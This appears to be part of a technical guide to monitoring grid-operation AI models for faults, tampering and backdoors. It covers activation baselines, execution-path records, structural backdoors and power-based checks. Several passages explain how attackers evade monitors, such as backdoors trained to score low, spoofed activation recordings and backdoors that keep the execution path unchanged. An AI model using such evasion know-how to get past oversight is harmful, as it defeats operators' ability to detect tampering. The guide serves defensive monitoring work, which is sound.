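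In AEGIS, Oygenblik would limit the delay by logging only after an anomalous event, but a silent failure may never produce one. Even if an event does trigger logging, the log starts after the inference that engineers most want to examine. If only one input was manipulated, the model would already have processed it.

With a rolling buffer, the program can always keep the last ten minutes of activations in memory and save them when the monitor flags something, so the recording includes what happened before the flag. For the example network, ten minutes of activations take up only 230 kB. To catch failures that show up only in the activations, the monitor has to check every inference. With a large model, it could compute summaries each time and save the full activations only when a summary looks abnormal. It could also save the full activations for a random one in every 1,000 inferences, so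 that engineers can look for problems that the summaries miss.

### Where to run the monitor

A monitor on the same machine as the model can read activations with little delay. However, an intruder who controls the machine can switch the monitor off or loosen its limits, and one crash can stop both the monitor and the model.

The monitor's limits and records are safer on a separate computer. If data can only flow from the model's machine to that computer, someone who breaks into the monitor cannot use the link to reach the grid's control systems. Alarms then need another route to the control room. The code that collects the activations still runs on the model's machine, so an intruder there could send the monitor a recording of normal activations.

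The monitor can detect this by running its own copy of the model on readings received directly from the sensors. The example network needs only 7,200 multiplications per inference, so running a copy takes almost no computing power, while a large model might need a second GPU. If the copy's activations differ from the reported ones by more than rounding error, the weights, the code, the readings or the report must have changed. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that is present in both copies or a false reading that reaches both, so the monitor also needs a record of normal activations.

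## Recording normal layer activations

The example network is unlikely to produce the same 96 activations twice, so a monitor cannot rely on exact matches with past activations. It needs a baseline, a stored record of normal inferences in a simpler form, such as which neurons were active or how large each activation usually gets. The monitor flags any inference that does not fit the baseline. It misses failures that show up only in details the baseline leaves out. Whichever method the operator chooses, the monitor also misses wrong answers that come with ordinary activations.

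The methods below come from research on image classifiers, vehicles and language models. None of the experiments used a grid model.

### On/off patterns

The simplest record keeps only whether each neuron's activation was above zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, introduced this method for image classifiers with ReLU layers. It has four steps:

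1. Run the training data through the finished model again and keep the inferences with correct answers.
2. For each of these, write 1 for every neuron in a chosen layer with an activation above zero, and 0 for every other neuron. Store the resulting pattern in the set Z for the class that the model predicted.
3. Choose a tolerance γ, the number of positions in which a new pattern may differ from a stored one. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance, H.
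4. In operation, compare the new pattern p with the set Z that belongs to the model's answer. Flag the inference if H(p, q) > γ for every stored pattern q in Z.

Suppose the operator tracks eight of the 32 neurons in h₂. Cheng and colleagues recommend tracking the neurons that influence the answer most, which in the last layer before the output are those with the largest weights, ignoring sign. To keep the example short, let the "stable" set hold only three patterns and let γ be 1.

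| Inference answered "stable" | Eight activations | Pattern | Distance to 11100010 | Distance to 10100111 | Distance to 00011010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 0.8, 0, 1.3, 0, 0, 2.1, 0.4, 0 | 10100110 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Pass |
| Heatwave, two lines out | 0, 0.9, 0, 1.7, 0, 0.6, 0, 1.1 | 01010101 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Flag |

The second answer may still be right. The flag means only that the model output "stable" with a combination of active neurons unlike those recorded for its earlier correct "stable" answers.

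The tolerance γ determines how many errors the monitor misses and how many unnecessary flags it raises. Cheng and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that got 1.19% of validation images wrong. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and about 11% of the flagged images were errors. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6%, and about 32% of those were errors. These figures imply that the monitor caught about 69% of all errors with γ = 0 but only about 16% with γ = 2.

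A loose tolerance can also make the baseline useless. Eight neurons have only 256 possible patterns, and with γ = 1 each stored pattern matches nine of them, so a few dozen stored patterns could match all 256. Sateesan and Dushku had this problem with an early design that turned each inference into a 24-bit fingerprint. To keep false positives low, they had to tolerate differences in up to 10 bits, so a single stored fingerprint matched 27.1% of all possible ones.

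On/off patterns also don't record the size of an activation. Activations of 0.4 and 4 × 10³⁰ both count as 1, so a corrupted weight could ruin the calculation without changing the pattern.

### Ranges

To keep the information about size, the monitor can store the smallest and largest activation of each neuron j over n normal inferences,

Lⱼ = min(hⱼ⁽¹⁾, …, hⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾) and Uⱼ = max(hⱼ⁽¹⁾, …, hⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾),

and flag a new inference if any hⱼ is below Lⱼ or above Uⱼ. For two neurons, these ranges form a rectangle. Researchers call the version for any number of neurons a box.

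This example uses two neurons of h₂ and six normal inferences. The activations were (2.1, 0.2), (2.4, 0.3) and (1.9, 0.1) on three winter nights, and (0.3, 1.6), (0.2, 1.9) and (0.4, 1.7) on three summer afternoons. The box therefore runs from 0.2 to 2.4 for the first neuron and from 0.1 to 1.9 for the second. If a bit flip raises the first neuron's activation to 3.6, the monitor flags the inference.

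However, an inference at (2.2, 1.8) passes, even though the two neurons were never high together in the normal data. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, reduce this empty space by grouping similar inferences and drawing a box around each group. This gives a winter box (1.9 to 2.4 and 0.1 to 0.3) and a summer box (0.2 to 0.4 and 1.6 to 1.9), which together cover about 4% of the original box. The inference at (2.2, 1.8) lies outside both, but so does one at (1.2, 0.9), which might be an ordinary spring morning. Smaller boxes catch more abnormal inferences, but they need normal data from more conditions.

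Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations from inferences that the model got wrong. Their monitor accepts an inference that falls only in a box of correct answers, labels it uncertain if it falls in both kinds of box, and rejects it otherwise. The operator of a stability model could draw both kinds of box from simulated cases, for which it knows the right answers. If the two kinds overlap heavily, activations in that layer do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the operator should check the overlap before relying on the monitor.

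Small, harmless changes in the input can push an activation just past its limit. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, met this problem on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in lighting caused false alarms. His solution was to calculate how far each activation could move if every input value changed by up to Δ, and to widen the box accordingly. For neuron j in the first layer of the example network, the weighted sum can move by at most

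rⱼ = Δ · Σᵢ |W₁,ⱼᵢ|.

If the absolute values of the neuron's weights add up to 12 and each reading may be off by 0.01 on the model's input scale, then rⱼ is 0.12. The monitor widens the neuron's range at both ends to allow for this movement in every recorded inference. It then passes the resulting ranges through the next layer to get limits for h₂.

On the track, this reduced false positives from 0.62% to 0.125% of normal inferences. At the example network's rate, false flags would drop from 536 to 108 a day. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as well as before, though Cheng gives no detection rates and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some of the monitors he tried had no false positives but also raised few warnings when something was wrong.

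The monitor never flags an input within Δ of a recorded one, so an attacker who keeps manipulated readings within Δ of a recorded input will always get past it. The operator should therefore set Δ no higher than the normal error of the sensors.

### Ranges for each predicted class

TERMon combines ranges with the idea of a separate baseline for each answer. Instead of individual neurons, it monitors eight summary values, or features:

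- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- the mean activation and the share of zeros in the first layer
- the largest activation in a later layer
- the highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

For each predicted class c and feature j, Sateesan and Dushku set the permitted range as

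[Q(α/2d), Q(1 − α/2d)],

where Q(p) is the value that a share p of normal inferences fall below, α is the false-positive rate that the designer will accept and d is the number of features. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inferences that the monitor flags. With α = 1% and d = 8, each range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.0625% of values. The monitor flags an inference if any feature leaves the range for the predicted class. Because the eight features share out the 1% between them, the total should not exceed about 1%. The full set of ranges is called an envelope.

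Sateesan and Dushku built the envelope from 50,000 normal inferences of the ten-class image classifier described earlier. That is about 5,000 per class, so only about three images lie beyond each limit. The monitor flagged 1.03% of 8,000 new images.

It worked well on corrupted weights. On the ten models that bit flips had seriously damaged, it flagged between 66.5% and 100% of inferences, with a mean of 88.1%. On the eight harmlessly corrupted models, it flagged 1.0% to 1.1%, the same as on the intact model. The mean is less reliable than it looks because nine of the ten damaged models came from only two sequences of flips. Still, the general result is plausible because harmful flips tend to produce enormous activations.

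TERMon missed most of the unfamiliar and manipulated images. The table shows the share of inferences it flagged and the share flagged using the Mahalanobis distance, which is calculated from the same eight features and explained in the next part.

| Inputs | TERMon | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 1.03% | 1% |
| Normal images, heavily corrupted weights | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| Photographs of house numbers, from a foreign dataset | 13.6% | 4.9% |
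| Images manipulated in ten small steps | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| Images manipulated in one step | 1.3% | About 1% |

The two rows for manipulated images count only those that fooled the classifier. The foreign images, which show house numbers, are hard to tell from normal ones because some normal images also produce low confidence and high entropy. A monitor that is allowed to flag only 1% of normal images has to let both through.

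Using separate ranges for each predicted class helped only with some manipulated images. The monitor flagged 16.1% of the images manipulated in ten steps with separate ranges, and 4.1% with one set of ranges for all classes. If a manipulation makes the model call a ship a truck, the activations may be ordinary for the dataset but unusual for a truck. Both versions detected corrupted weights at the same mean rate.

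How easily the monitor detects a change also depends on whether the change affects one feature strongly or many features slightly. The monitor flagged 76.2% of images with severely reduced contrast, because contrast directly changes the standard deviation of the input. It flagged 15.3% of images with heavy fog and less than 6% of images with any other kind of corruption, such as noise or blur. A drifting clock in the example grid would probably be hard to detect from such summaries, because it changes only the voltage angle and current angle from one unit. Changing these two readings barely moves the mean or standard deviation of all 80.

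Conditioning on the example network's answer requires two envelopes, one for "stable" and one for "unstable". Nearly all live answers are "stable", so the operator would have to build the "unstable" envelope largely from simulated cases.

On a small programmable chip, TERMon's check uses about 7% of the logic and takes two clock cycles, or roughly 15 nanoseconds at full speed. The estimated power is 151 milliwatts. These figures exclude calculating the eight features, which an ordinary processor does in the prototype. In a control centre, the check would take a few lines of software, so the hardware design matters mainly for devices in the field.

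The final version stores the exact limits. An earlier version rounded them outwards to equally spaced values, which widened the ranges and reduced detection for one badly damaged model from 66.6% to 2.0%.

Sateesan and Dushku do not claim to cover faults in arithmetic, activations or the program's control flow. They also assume that nobody tampers with the features, switches the monitor off or designs inputs to evade it. They flipped bits at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose which bits to flip.

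### One distance for all values

Separate ranges miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account by measuring how far the values x lie from their normal average μ, given how they normally vary together:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each value varies and how strongly each pair of values moves together. Engineers estimate μ and Σ from normal inferences and flag any inference whose D is above a chosen limit.

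Suppose two neurons both average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). If both are at 1.3, the Mahalanobis distance D is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If one is at 1.3 and the other at 0.7, D is about 6.7. Checking each neuron separately against a range of 0.4 to 1.6 would pass both inferences, although the second is very unusual.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use this distance to detect backdoors and manipulated prompts in language models. Each layer of such a model takes in a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes on an updated list of the same length. Their method looks at how much each layer changes the list, on the assumption that the changes are regular for normal prompts. It works as follows:

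1. For each layer ℓ, take the hidden state h at the last word or word fragment of the prompt and calculate the change δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ.
2. Compare every number in δ_ℓ with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 200 normal prompts, and combine the results into one score per layer, s_ℓ = √Σᵢ[(δ_ℓ,ᵢ − μ_ℓ,ᵢ)/σ_ℓ,ᵢ]².
3. Rescale the layer scores so that they are comparable, and calculate the Mahalanobis distance of the whole set of scores.
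4. If the distance exceeds the limit, withhold the model's answer and return a safe message.

The models had between 28 and 48 layers, and 200 prompts are too few to estimate reliably how so many scores vary together. Min and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain covariance matrix towards a simpler one.

The tests covered 56 backdoored versions of four language models. On average, the monitor missed 0.7% and 0.9% of triggered prompts for two of the models, and 6.8% and 9.4% for the other two. The two higher averages each include one version that also showed the backdoor behaviour on normal prompts, so the monitor had no clean baseline to compare it with. Monitoring slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

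These results came with a false-positive rate of between 12.5% and 15.7%. A rate of 14% would mean about 12,000 false flags a day for the example network, far too many to review. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that answers staff questions, where a false flag means someone has to try again. A baseline built from general instructions did not work for emails or questions about code, so the baseline also has to match the task.

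The method therefore suits the language models and AI agents that utilities are beginning to use more than stability models. It does not apply directly to the example network, because h₁ and h₂ have different lengths and cannot be subtracted from each other.

### Detectors trained on known faults

The methods so far learn only from normal inferences. If engineers can simulate faults, they can also train a detector on labelled examples of normal and faulty inferences.

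Geissler, Qutub and colleagues recorded normal layer activations for image models in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023). They noticed that harmful memory faults usually raise a few activations by a large amount, while harmful input faults, such as noise, shift many activations slightly. Activation percentiles can distinguish the two, because a memory fault first moves the highest percentile and an input fault also moves the low and middle ones.

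Their models consist mostly of convolutional layers, which scan the image with a set of small filters and produce one grid of activations, called a feature map, for each filter. The monitor does the following:

1. It adds up the activations in each feature map, which leaves one number per filter.
2. It takes the minimum, the maximum and every tenth percentile in between. These 11 values are the layer's quantile markers.
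3. It compares each marker q with the lowest and highest values, q_min and q_max, that the marker reached on fault-free data. For any q that is not below q_min, the score is f = ½[tanh((q − q_max)/(|q_max| + ε)) + 1], where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A similar formula covers values below q_min.
4. It passes the scores to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about individual scores, which decides whether a fault has changed the model's output and of what kind.

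If q_max is 10, for example, a marker at 5 scores 0.27, a marker at 10 scores 0.5 and a marker at 30 scores 0.98. Engineers can read the tree to see which marker led to the decision.

With a small selection of markers, the detector reached up to about 96% precision (the share of flagged inferences that were faulty) and 98% recall (the share of faulty inferences that were flagged). Two to four markers from two or three layers preserved at least 95% of the full set's performance. Two markers were enough for one object-detection model with 75 convolutional layers and 825 markers. Monitoring only the selected markers increased running time by 0.3% to 1.6% for the object-detection models, but by 10.7% and 53.8% for two smaller image classifiers.

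The precision would be much lower in normal operation. Geissler and colleagues used about two faulty inferences for every fault-free one, while a working grid model might have one faulty inference in 10,000, or even fewer. At one in 10,000, a detector with 98% recall that wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal inferences would raise about 30 false flags for every true one. This kind of detector also learns the faults in its training data, so there is less reason to expect it to recognise a grid condition that nobody simulated.

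*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such a detector into the chip that runs the model. Hardware counters record statistics for each layer, including the mean, the variance, the share of activations near zero, the entropy and the difference from a stored normal profile. A trained classifier then uses these statistics to detect whether someone has flipped bits in the weights. If it detects an attack, the system also ranks the layers by how far their statistics have shifted, so engineers know where to look.

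The reported detection accuracy is at least 95% for most of the image models and between 74% and 95% for language models. It is highest, at 95% to 98%, for bit flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its magnitude. Bit flips in the mantissa, which holds the digits, usually do little damage, and accuracy for them is 70% to 75% with 10% to 15% false positives.

In a separate test, the detector reached 91.3% accuracy on single random bit flips, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy on the separate bit groups. Because 23 of the 32 bits in a standard weight belong to the mantissa, those figures would suggest about 79%. The loss, which measures how far an answer is from the correct one, is also among the most useful statistics in the paper's ranking, but it is unclear how a live monitor would obtain it.

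The hardware design adds less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to the time per inference. With only 20 counters, the added time falls to about 6%. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy with a large software classifier on a graphics processor but measured these overheads on a much smaller circuit, so the circuit's own accuracy is unknown. They mention the energy sector as an application but leave harmless changes in the input data to future work. This is a serious gap for a grid model, because load and weather change all the time.

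### Which layers and how many values

A fault in the weights can affect only the layers that come after it. In the example network, a flipped bit in W₂ leaves h₁ unchanged. A flipped bit in w affects only the score s, so the operator should record s as well as the two layers, for 97 values in total.

Recording every layer of a deep model may take too many resources. Geissler and colleagues found that the best pair of markers usually included one from the last few layers, which catches memory faults wherever they occur, and one from the first half, which helps to recognise input faults. For language models, Min and colleagues found that the best layer to record varied with the threat. Prompts designed to bypass safety rules stood out in early layers, instructions hidden in documents in middle layers, and backdoors mostly in later layers, though the exact layer for backdoors differed between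 models. They describe this evidence as preliminary, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single layer.

Recording more activation values does not necessarily improve detection. When Sateesan and Dushku gave the Mahalanobis detector 128 averages from one layer instead of the eight features, its detection of heavily corrupted weights fell from 66.4% to 1.3%, because the many values that did not react to the fault obscured the few that did. Adding averages from all three convolutional layers to the eight features, for 232 values in total, raised detection of foreign images only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

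Giving each value its own range causes a different problem when there are many values, because all the ranges share one allowance for false positives. If the operator accepts false positives on 1% of normal inferences and monitors 97 values, each of the 194 upper and lower limits may exclude only about one normal inference in 19,400. The ranges become wide, and estimating them takes far more data than TERMon's eight features need. The lower limit is also useless for a ReLU neuron that is often at zero, because the limit is zero and the activation can never fall below it.

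A sensible approach is to start with all 97 values, inject simulated faults into a copy of the model and keep the values that react. The operator should judge these values at the false-positive rate it plans to use. For example, output entropy scored 0.836 for telling normal images from house numbers on a common overall measure of separation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it detected only 2.8% of the house numbers when false positives were limited to 1%.

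### Separate checks or one score

The evidence is mixed on whether to check each value separately or combine them into one score. Sateesan and Dushku favour separate checks because a combined score dilutes the signal from a fault that strongly affects one value. In their contrast test, checking the input's standard deviation alone detected 82.4% of the altered images, while the Mahalanobis distance over all eight features detected 27.6%.

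Min and colleagues argue for a combined score because a backdoor may disturb many layers a little, without any one layer looking abnormal. In their own results for one backdoored model, however, a single late layer separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly, while the combined score missed 10% of the triggered prompts.

Corrupted weights often produce a few enormous activations, so separate ranges are a good way to detect them. Unfamiliar grid conditions seem more likely to produce unusual combinations of ordinary values, which favours a combined score, although this needs testing on a grid model. The example network is small enough to use both checks. If each has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the total is at most 1%. Separate ranges also let the monitor report which value was out of range, which gives an engineer somewhere to start.

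With either choice, an attacker who knows how the monitor works can adapt to it. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors to produce low monitor scores, up to 76.5% of triggered prompts went undetected.

### Models that output a number

A demand forecast has no predicted class, so the operator has to decide which normal inferences to compare it with. The simplest choice is to use all of them, as Cheng did on the race track, where the network produced positions for the car to steer towards. But one range then has to cover every situation. For example, a neuron's activation in a forecasting model might rise from about 0.6 when the forecast is 3,000 megawatts to about 3.6 when it is 9,000. An overall range of 0.3 to 4.0 would accept an activation of 3.0 for a forecast of 4,000 megawatts, where the usual value is about 1.1.

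The operator could divide the forecasts into bands of 1,000 megawatts and treat each band as a class. The bands should overlap, so that a forecast of 4,999 megawatts does not face very different limits from one of 5,001. Another option is to fit a line that predicts the activation from the forecast ŷ, and to set the range on the difference,

rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼŷ).

With aⱼ = −0.9 and bⱼ = 0.0005, the expected activation at 4,000 megawatts is 1.1, and an activation of 3.0 gives a difference of 1.9. If the difference normally stays within 0.4 either way, the monitor flags the inference. This method fits one baseline to all the data, but it works only if the relationship is close to a straight line.

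Both options compare the activations with the model's own output, so they miss a fault that changes both together. If a broken temperature sensor reports a heatwave, the activations and the forecast will both look right for a very hot day. To catch this, the operator can group normal inferences by conditions it knows independently, such as the hour and the temperature from another weather service. The activations would then look wrong if the evening was actually mild. Each extra condition leaves fewer normal inferences in each group, so the operator should add only those that clearly change the model's activations.

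## Recording normal execution paths

A backdoor in the program could make it return "stable" under a chosen condition. An activation baseline would miss this because h₁ and h₂ stay correct, but a record of normal execution paths could reveal it because the added code changes which operations run.

### How much the path varies

A fixed network runs the same operations for every input. The example program has only two normal paths, one for complete readings and one for readings with a gap, so any other path is suspect, even if it occurs only once.

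Other models have many legitimate paths. A network with early exits has an extra output partway through and stops there if that output's confidence score is high enough. In a network with expert routing, a router chooses which of several sub-networks will process each input. If each of ten layers uses two out of eight experts, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and most of them will never occur in a test. The surrounding program may also contain conditional code, such as a separate routine for a part of the grid that has disconnected from the rest.

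For these models, the operator also has to learn how often each branch normally runs. Oygenblik plans to record such frequencies in AEGIS.

### Building the record

The record starts from two maps of the inference code. A control-flow graph divides the code into basic blocks, which are stretches without branches, and shows which block may follow which. A data-flow graph shows which step produces each value and which steps use it. The procedure is as follows:

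1. Build both graphs from a verified copy of the program, on a trusted machine.
2. Run known-good inputs through the program with logging switched on. Include rare cases, such as missing readings.
3. Store each path and how often it occurred. If there are too many paths, store the transitions between blocks instead.
4. Review any code that the graph permits but no test input reached. It may be error handling, or it may be a hidden function.
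5. In operation, compare each live trace with the record. Flag a forbidden transition immediately, and compare frequencies over a longer period.

Suppose that the example program makes 604,800 inferences in a normal week, of which 603,900 have all their readings and 900 have a gap. No other path occurs. If a path is absent from n independent inferences, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Here that limit is about one in 200,000, so an unseen path could still occur once every two or three days. A new path therefore doesn't prove tampering, and an engineer should first check whether the control-flow graph permits it.

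*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this procedure to programs that use a GPU. The main processor sends the GPU small programs called kernels, each of which performs an operation such as multiplying matrices. WarpGuard builds a control-flow graph for the main program and for every kernel. It also lists which kernels may run at each point where the main program launches one, and with how many threads. The list matters because an attacker could swap in a different but legitimate model, such as one trained for another season, and every kernel would still follow its own normal path even though the wrong kernel was running.

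A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each one would produce far too much data. The threads run in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard writes one record per group. If a group splits at a branch, WarpGuard writes separate records.

Storing a list of permitted functions is not enough to catch every attack. To test the system, Lindenmeier and colleagues overflowed a memory buffer so that a kernel jumped to a function it should never have run. The function was part of the kernel's code, so a check of which blocks had run found nothing wrong, but a check of the transitions between blocks caught the attack.

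They did not test swapped kernels or altered thread counts, though they argue that the launch lists would reveal both. In the prototype, a person has to compare the launches with the lists. The prototype collects the main processor's path but does not check it. An attacker who controls a kernel might also alter the log before the main processor reads it.

On a small computer of the kind used in robots, logging every block slowed eight AI models by a factor of 15.5 to 120, compared with 1.9 to 6.9 for logging only the start of each function. Block-level logging could therefore be too slow for a model that analyses live video. The example network has one second for each inference, so if an inference takes one millisecond without logging, even a 120-fold slowdown would be acceptable.

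### Testing a change in early exits

Suppose that the operator adds an early exit to the example network. After the first layer, the program computes

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h₁ + c)),

where training sets the extra weights v and the offset c. If p₁ is below 0.02 or above 0.98, the program answers immediately. Otherwise it continues to the second layer.

On normal weekdays, 70% of inferences between 2 and 3 p.m. take the early exit. Today the share was 73%, or 2,628 out of 3,600. If the inferences were independent, the number of early exits, k, would average nq with a standard deviation of √(nq(1 − q)), where n is 3,600 and q is 0.7. The change, measured in standard deviations, is

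z = (k − nq) / √(nq(1 − q)) = (2,628 − 2,520) / 27.5 ≈ 3.9.

A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance in about one hour in 12,000, so it looks like strong evidence that something has changed.

But the inferences are not independent. The grid changes little from one second to the next, so early exits tend to come in long runs. Suppose that consecutive inferences have a correlation ρ of 0.9, and that the correlation fades geometrically as they get further apart. The hour then contains only as much information as

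n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) ≈ 189

independent inferences. With this correction, z falls to 0.9, and chance alone would produce such a difference in more than a third of all hours. The share would have to reach about 80% to lie three standard deviations above normal.

It is simpler to compare today's share with the shares at the same hour on many past days. The spread of those past shares already reflects the correlation and ordinary changes in weather and load.

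Some faults would show up sooner. For example, a corrupted weight might send every inference through the early exit. Under the assumptions above, ten minutes without a full-length inference would almost never happen by chance.

The share of early exits cannot reveal that an individual input was manipulated, because both exits are normal. If the program also logs p₁, the monitor can flag any inference that took the wrong branch for its p₁ value, such as an early exit when p₁ was 0.60. This check would miss an attacker who pushed p₁ down to 0.01. The operator also needs a separate activation baseline for each exit, because the program never computes h₂ when it stops early.

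### Backdoors in the model's structure

A structural backdoor is malicious logic in the computation graph itself. In the simplest version, an extra branch examines the input and normally outputs zero. When the attacker's trigger appears, the branch overrides the model's answer. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys research on these backdoors. Some have their own path, while others share the model's normal layers or combine several partial triggers in different places.

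An attacker can insert the extra logic while designing the model, or through a compromised compiler or export tool. If the compiler adds it, the source code looks clean. Retraining doesn't reliably remove the logic, because it changes the weights but leaves the structure in place. In one experiment that Childress and colleagues cite, a structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers reset the weights and retrained the model on clean data, while the success rate of an ordinary weight backdoor fell below 2%. Human review is also unreliable, as only 37% of professional reviewers in a user study noticed an inserted branch.

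It is unclear how common such backdoors are. A commercial scanner examined 4.47 million versions of public models and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds, some for suspected structural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these as suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis has shown that the branches can be triggered. Elsewhere, however, their survey describes some findings from the company behind the scanner as confirmed.

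The most direct defence is to compare the deployed graph with a reference graph. The example network has ten operations: two matrix multiplications, one weighted sum, three additions of offsets, two ReLU steps, the conversion to a probability and the final comparison. An eleventh operation, or an arrow that leads straight from the input to the answer, needs an explanation. The comparison should also cover the constants, because someone could raise the threshold for "unstable" from 0.5 to 0.99 without adding an operation or an arrow.

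Compilers complicate the comparison by merging and reordering operations. The operator can avoid this problem by using a trusted compiler to build the reference from the same source with the same settings, then comparing the two compiled graphs. If the same compromised compiler produced both builds, the graphs would match and the comparison would miss the tampering.

Without a reference, an engineer can still inspect the graph for warning signs, such as unexplained gates or custom operations that the source code does not contain. This static inspection is quick and needs no training data, but it often misses logic that an attacker has spread across several layers.

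In a formal check, a solver takes a normal input and either proves that no input within a small distance of it can activate the suspicious branch or returns one that can. The proof does not cover triggers outside that distance, and Childress and colleagues report that the method does not yet scale to large models. The example network, with 96 neurons, is probably small enough for this method.

These checks also do not establish whether the software that runs the graph is trustworthy. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that malware scanners and a graph-inspection tool failed to flag one kind of tampered machine-learning software.

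### Backdoors that keep the path the same

A structural backdoor does not need a branch in the code. Suppose that the altered example network computes its score as

s′ = s − 20·g(x),

where g(x) is 0 for ordinary readings and 1 when the trigger appears. If the true score s is 4, the model should answer "unstable" with a probability of 98%. With the trigger, s′ is −16 and the model answers "stable" with near certainty.

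The program can compute g from ordinary multiplications, additions and ReLU steps, which run for every input. The sequence of operations is therefore the same with or without the trigger, and only the values differ. If the operator recorded the normal paths from this version, the monitor would never flag it. Comparing the graph with a clean reference would still reveal the extra operations, but not a backdoor in the weights, which changes neither the graph nor the path.

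WarpGuard has the same limitation. An attacker who edits a kernel but keeps its branches leaves a normal trace, so the system also computes a hash of each kernel. In describing the design, Lindenmeier and colleagues say the hash covers the position and type of every instruction, which means it may miss a changed constant, but elsewhere they say it covers every byte. An operator should therefore hash the complete file. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that only change data inside the GPU.

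The data-flow graph can help with some of these cases. For example, it might show that the final score should depend only on h₂, w and b. If a monitor recalculates w·h₂ + b and gets 4 but the program reports −16, the mismatch reveals the tampering even when the trigger is unknown. This check works only if the monitor has a correct copy of that part of the calculation.

### Timing, power and processor counters

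If a vendor's device is sealed, the operator may have to infer from outside what it is doing. The easiest measurement is how long each inference takes. In the two-exit network, an early exit saves only about 2,080 multiplications, which take a modern processor a few microseconds at most, so ordinary operating system delays would hide the difference. Timing is more useful for a large model, where skipping the later layers may save many milliseconds.

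Power consumption gives more detail, because it varies with both the instructions and the data. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) used it to check small models on a microcontroller, a simple processor of the kind found in remote sensors. Before deployment, they ran the model 500 times on the same randomly chosen input and measured the power each time. They filtered out most of the noise, chose one recording as a template and calculated how closely each of the other 499 matched it. To check the device later, they ran the same input at least five more times and used a statistical test to compare the new similarity scores with the original 499.

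Paul and Zuzak tried this on four models with three kinds of tampering: a backdoor added by retraining, a final layer retrained on false labels, and changes to four values in the final layer. Across 1,600 test cases, the method detected every tampered model and raised no false alarms. The test design implies that 400 of these cases used intact models, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

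This is a promising way to check a device in a substation, but it is hard to apply to a control-centre server that runs many programs at once. Each device and each new version of the model needs its own template. Because the check uses a fixed test input, it can detect a change to the model but not an error in a live inference. Like any baseline, the template cannot reveal a backdoor that was already present when engineers recorded it. Paul and Zuzak also acknowledge that a failing component or a change in the environment could look like tampering.

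Many chips have built-in counters that record events such as executed instructions, branches and failed attempts to find data in fast memory, but small processors can often track only a few events at a time. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, combined counters with measurements of power, temperature, memory and network traffic, and sensor health on an experimental board. The aim was to tell whether a problem came from a degraded sensor, unfamiliar data, a cyber anomaly, a hardware fault or an overloaded system. Several of these could occur at once.

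The system identified the exact combination of causes in 90.8% to 92.7% of tests on three image models. For one of the models, a version that used only measurements of the model's own behaviour, such as its uncertainty, did so in 69.8%. The system most often confused hardware faults with overload, which both slow the system down. These results suggest that counters are more useful alongside other measurements than alone. They need confirmation because Darvishi calls some of the figures provisional and the cyber tests used harmless disturbances, such as bursts of network traffic, rather than backdoors.

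In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) propose a separate monitoring chip stacked on the AI chip. They didn't build the chip, but they took 20 measurements ten times a second from one model of NVIDIA GPU, for five minutes under each of six workloads. A memory attack and ordinary training both kept the GPU fully busy, but the attack drew 237 watts and training drew 349. The GPU drew 34 watts while data was being copied out of it, less than the 45 watts it drew when idle, and traffic to the main processor rose.

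The six workloads formed separate groups, but Benda and colleagues give no false-positive rate. Their imitation of cryptocurrency mining ran the same matrix multiplication as the training workload, so it may be poor evidence about real mining software. They acknowledge that hardware measurements may miss silent backdoors and quiet data theft. Ten readings a second are too few to follow a single inference that takes milliseconds. Such a monitor could perhaps detect an unauthorised program on the machine, but it would not show which exit the model took.

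Other programs can distort the measurements too. In earlier recordings by Benda and colleagues, a GPU that was supposed to be idle appeared 99% busy because other users' jobs were running on it. An operator who relies on power measurements or counters should give the model its own hardware, or at least record what else is running.

### Harmless changes to the path

Some path changes are part of normal maintenance. The table shows common causes and how an operator might deal with them.

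| Cause | What changes | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or library update | The kernels, or the order of operations | Record the paths again before the model returns to service |
| Different hardware, such as a spare server | The kernels that suit the chip | Keep a separate record for each type of hardware |
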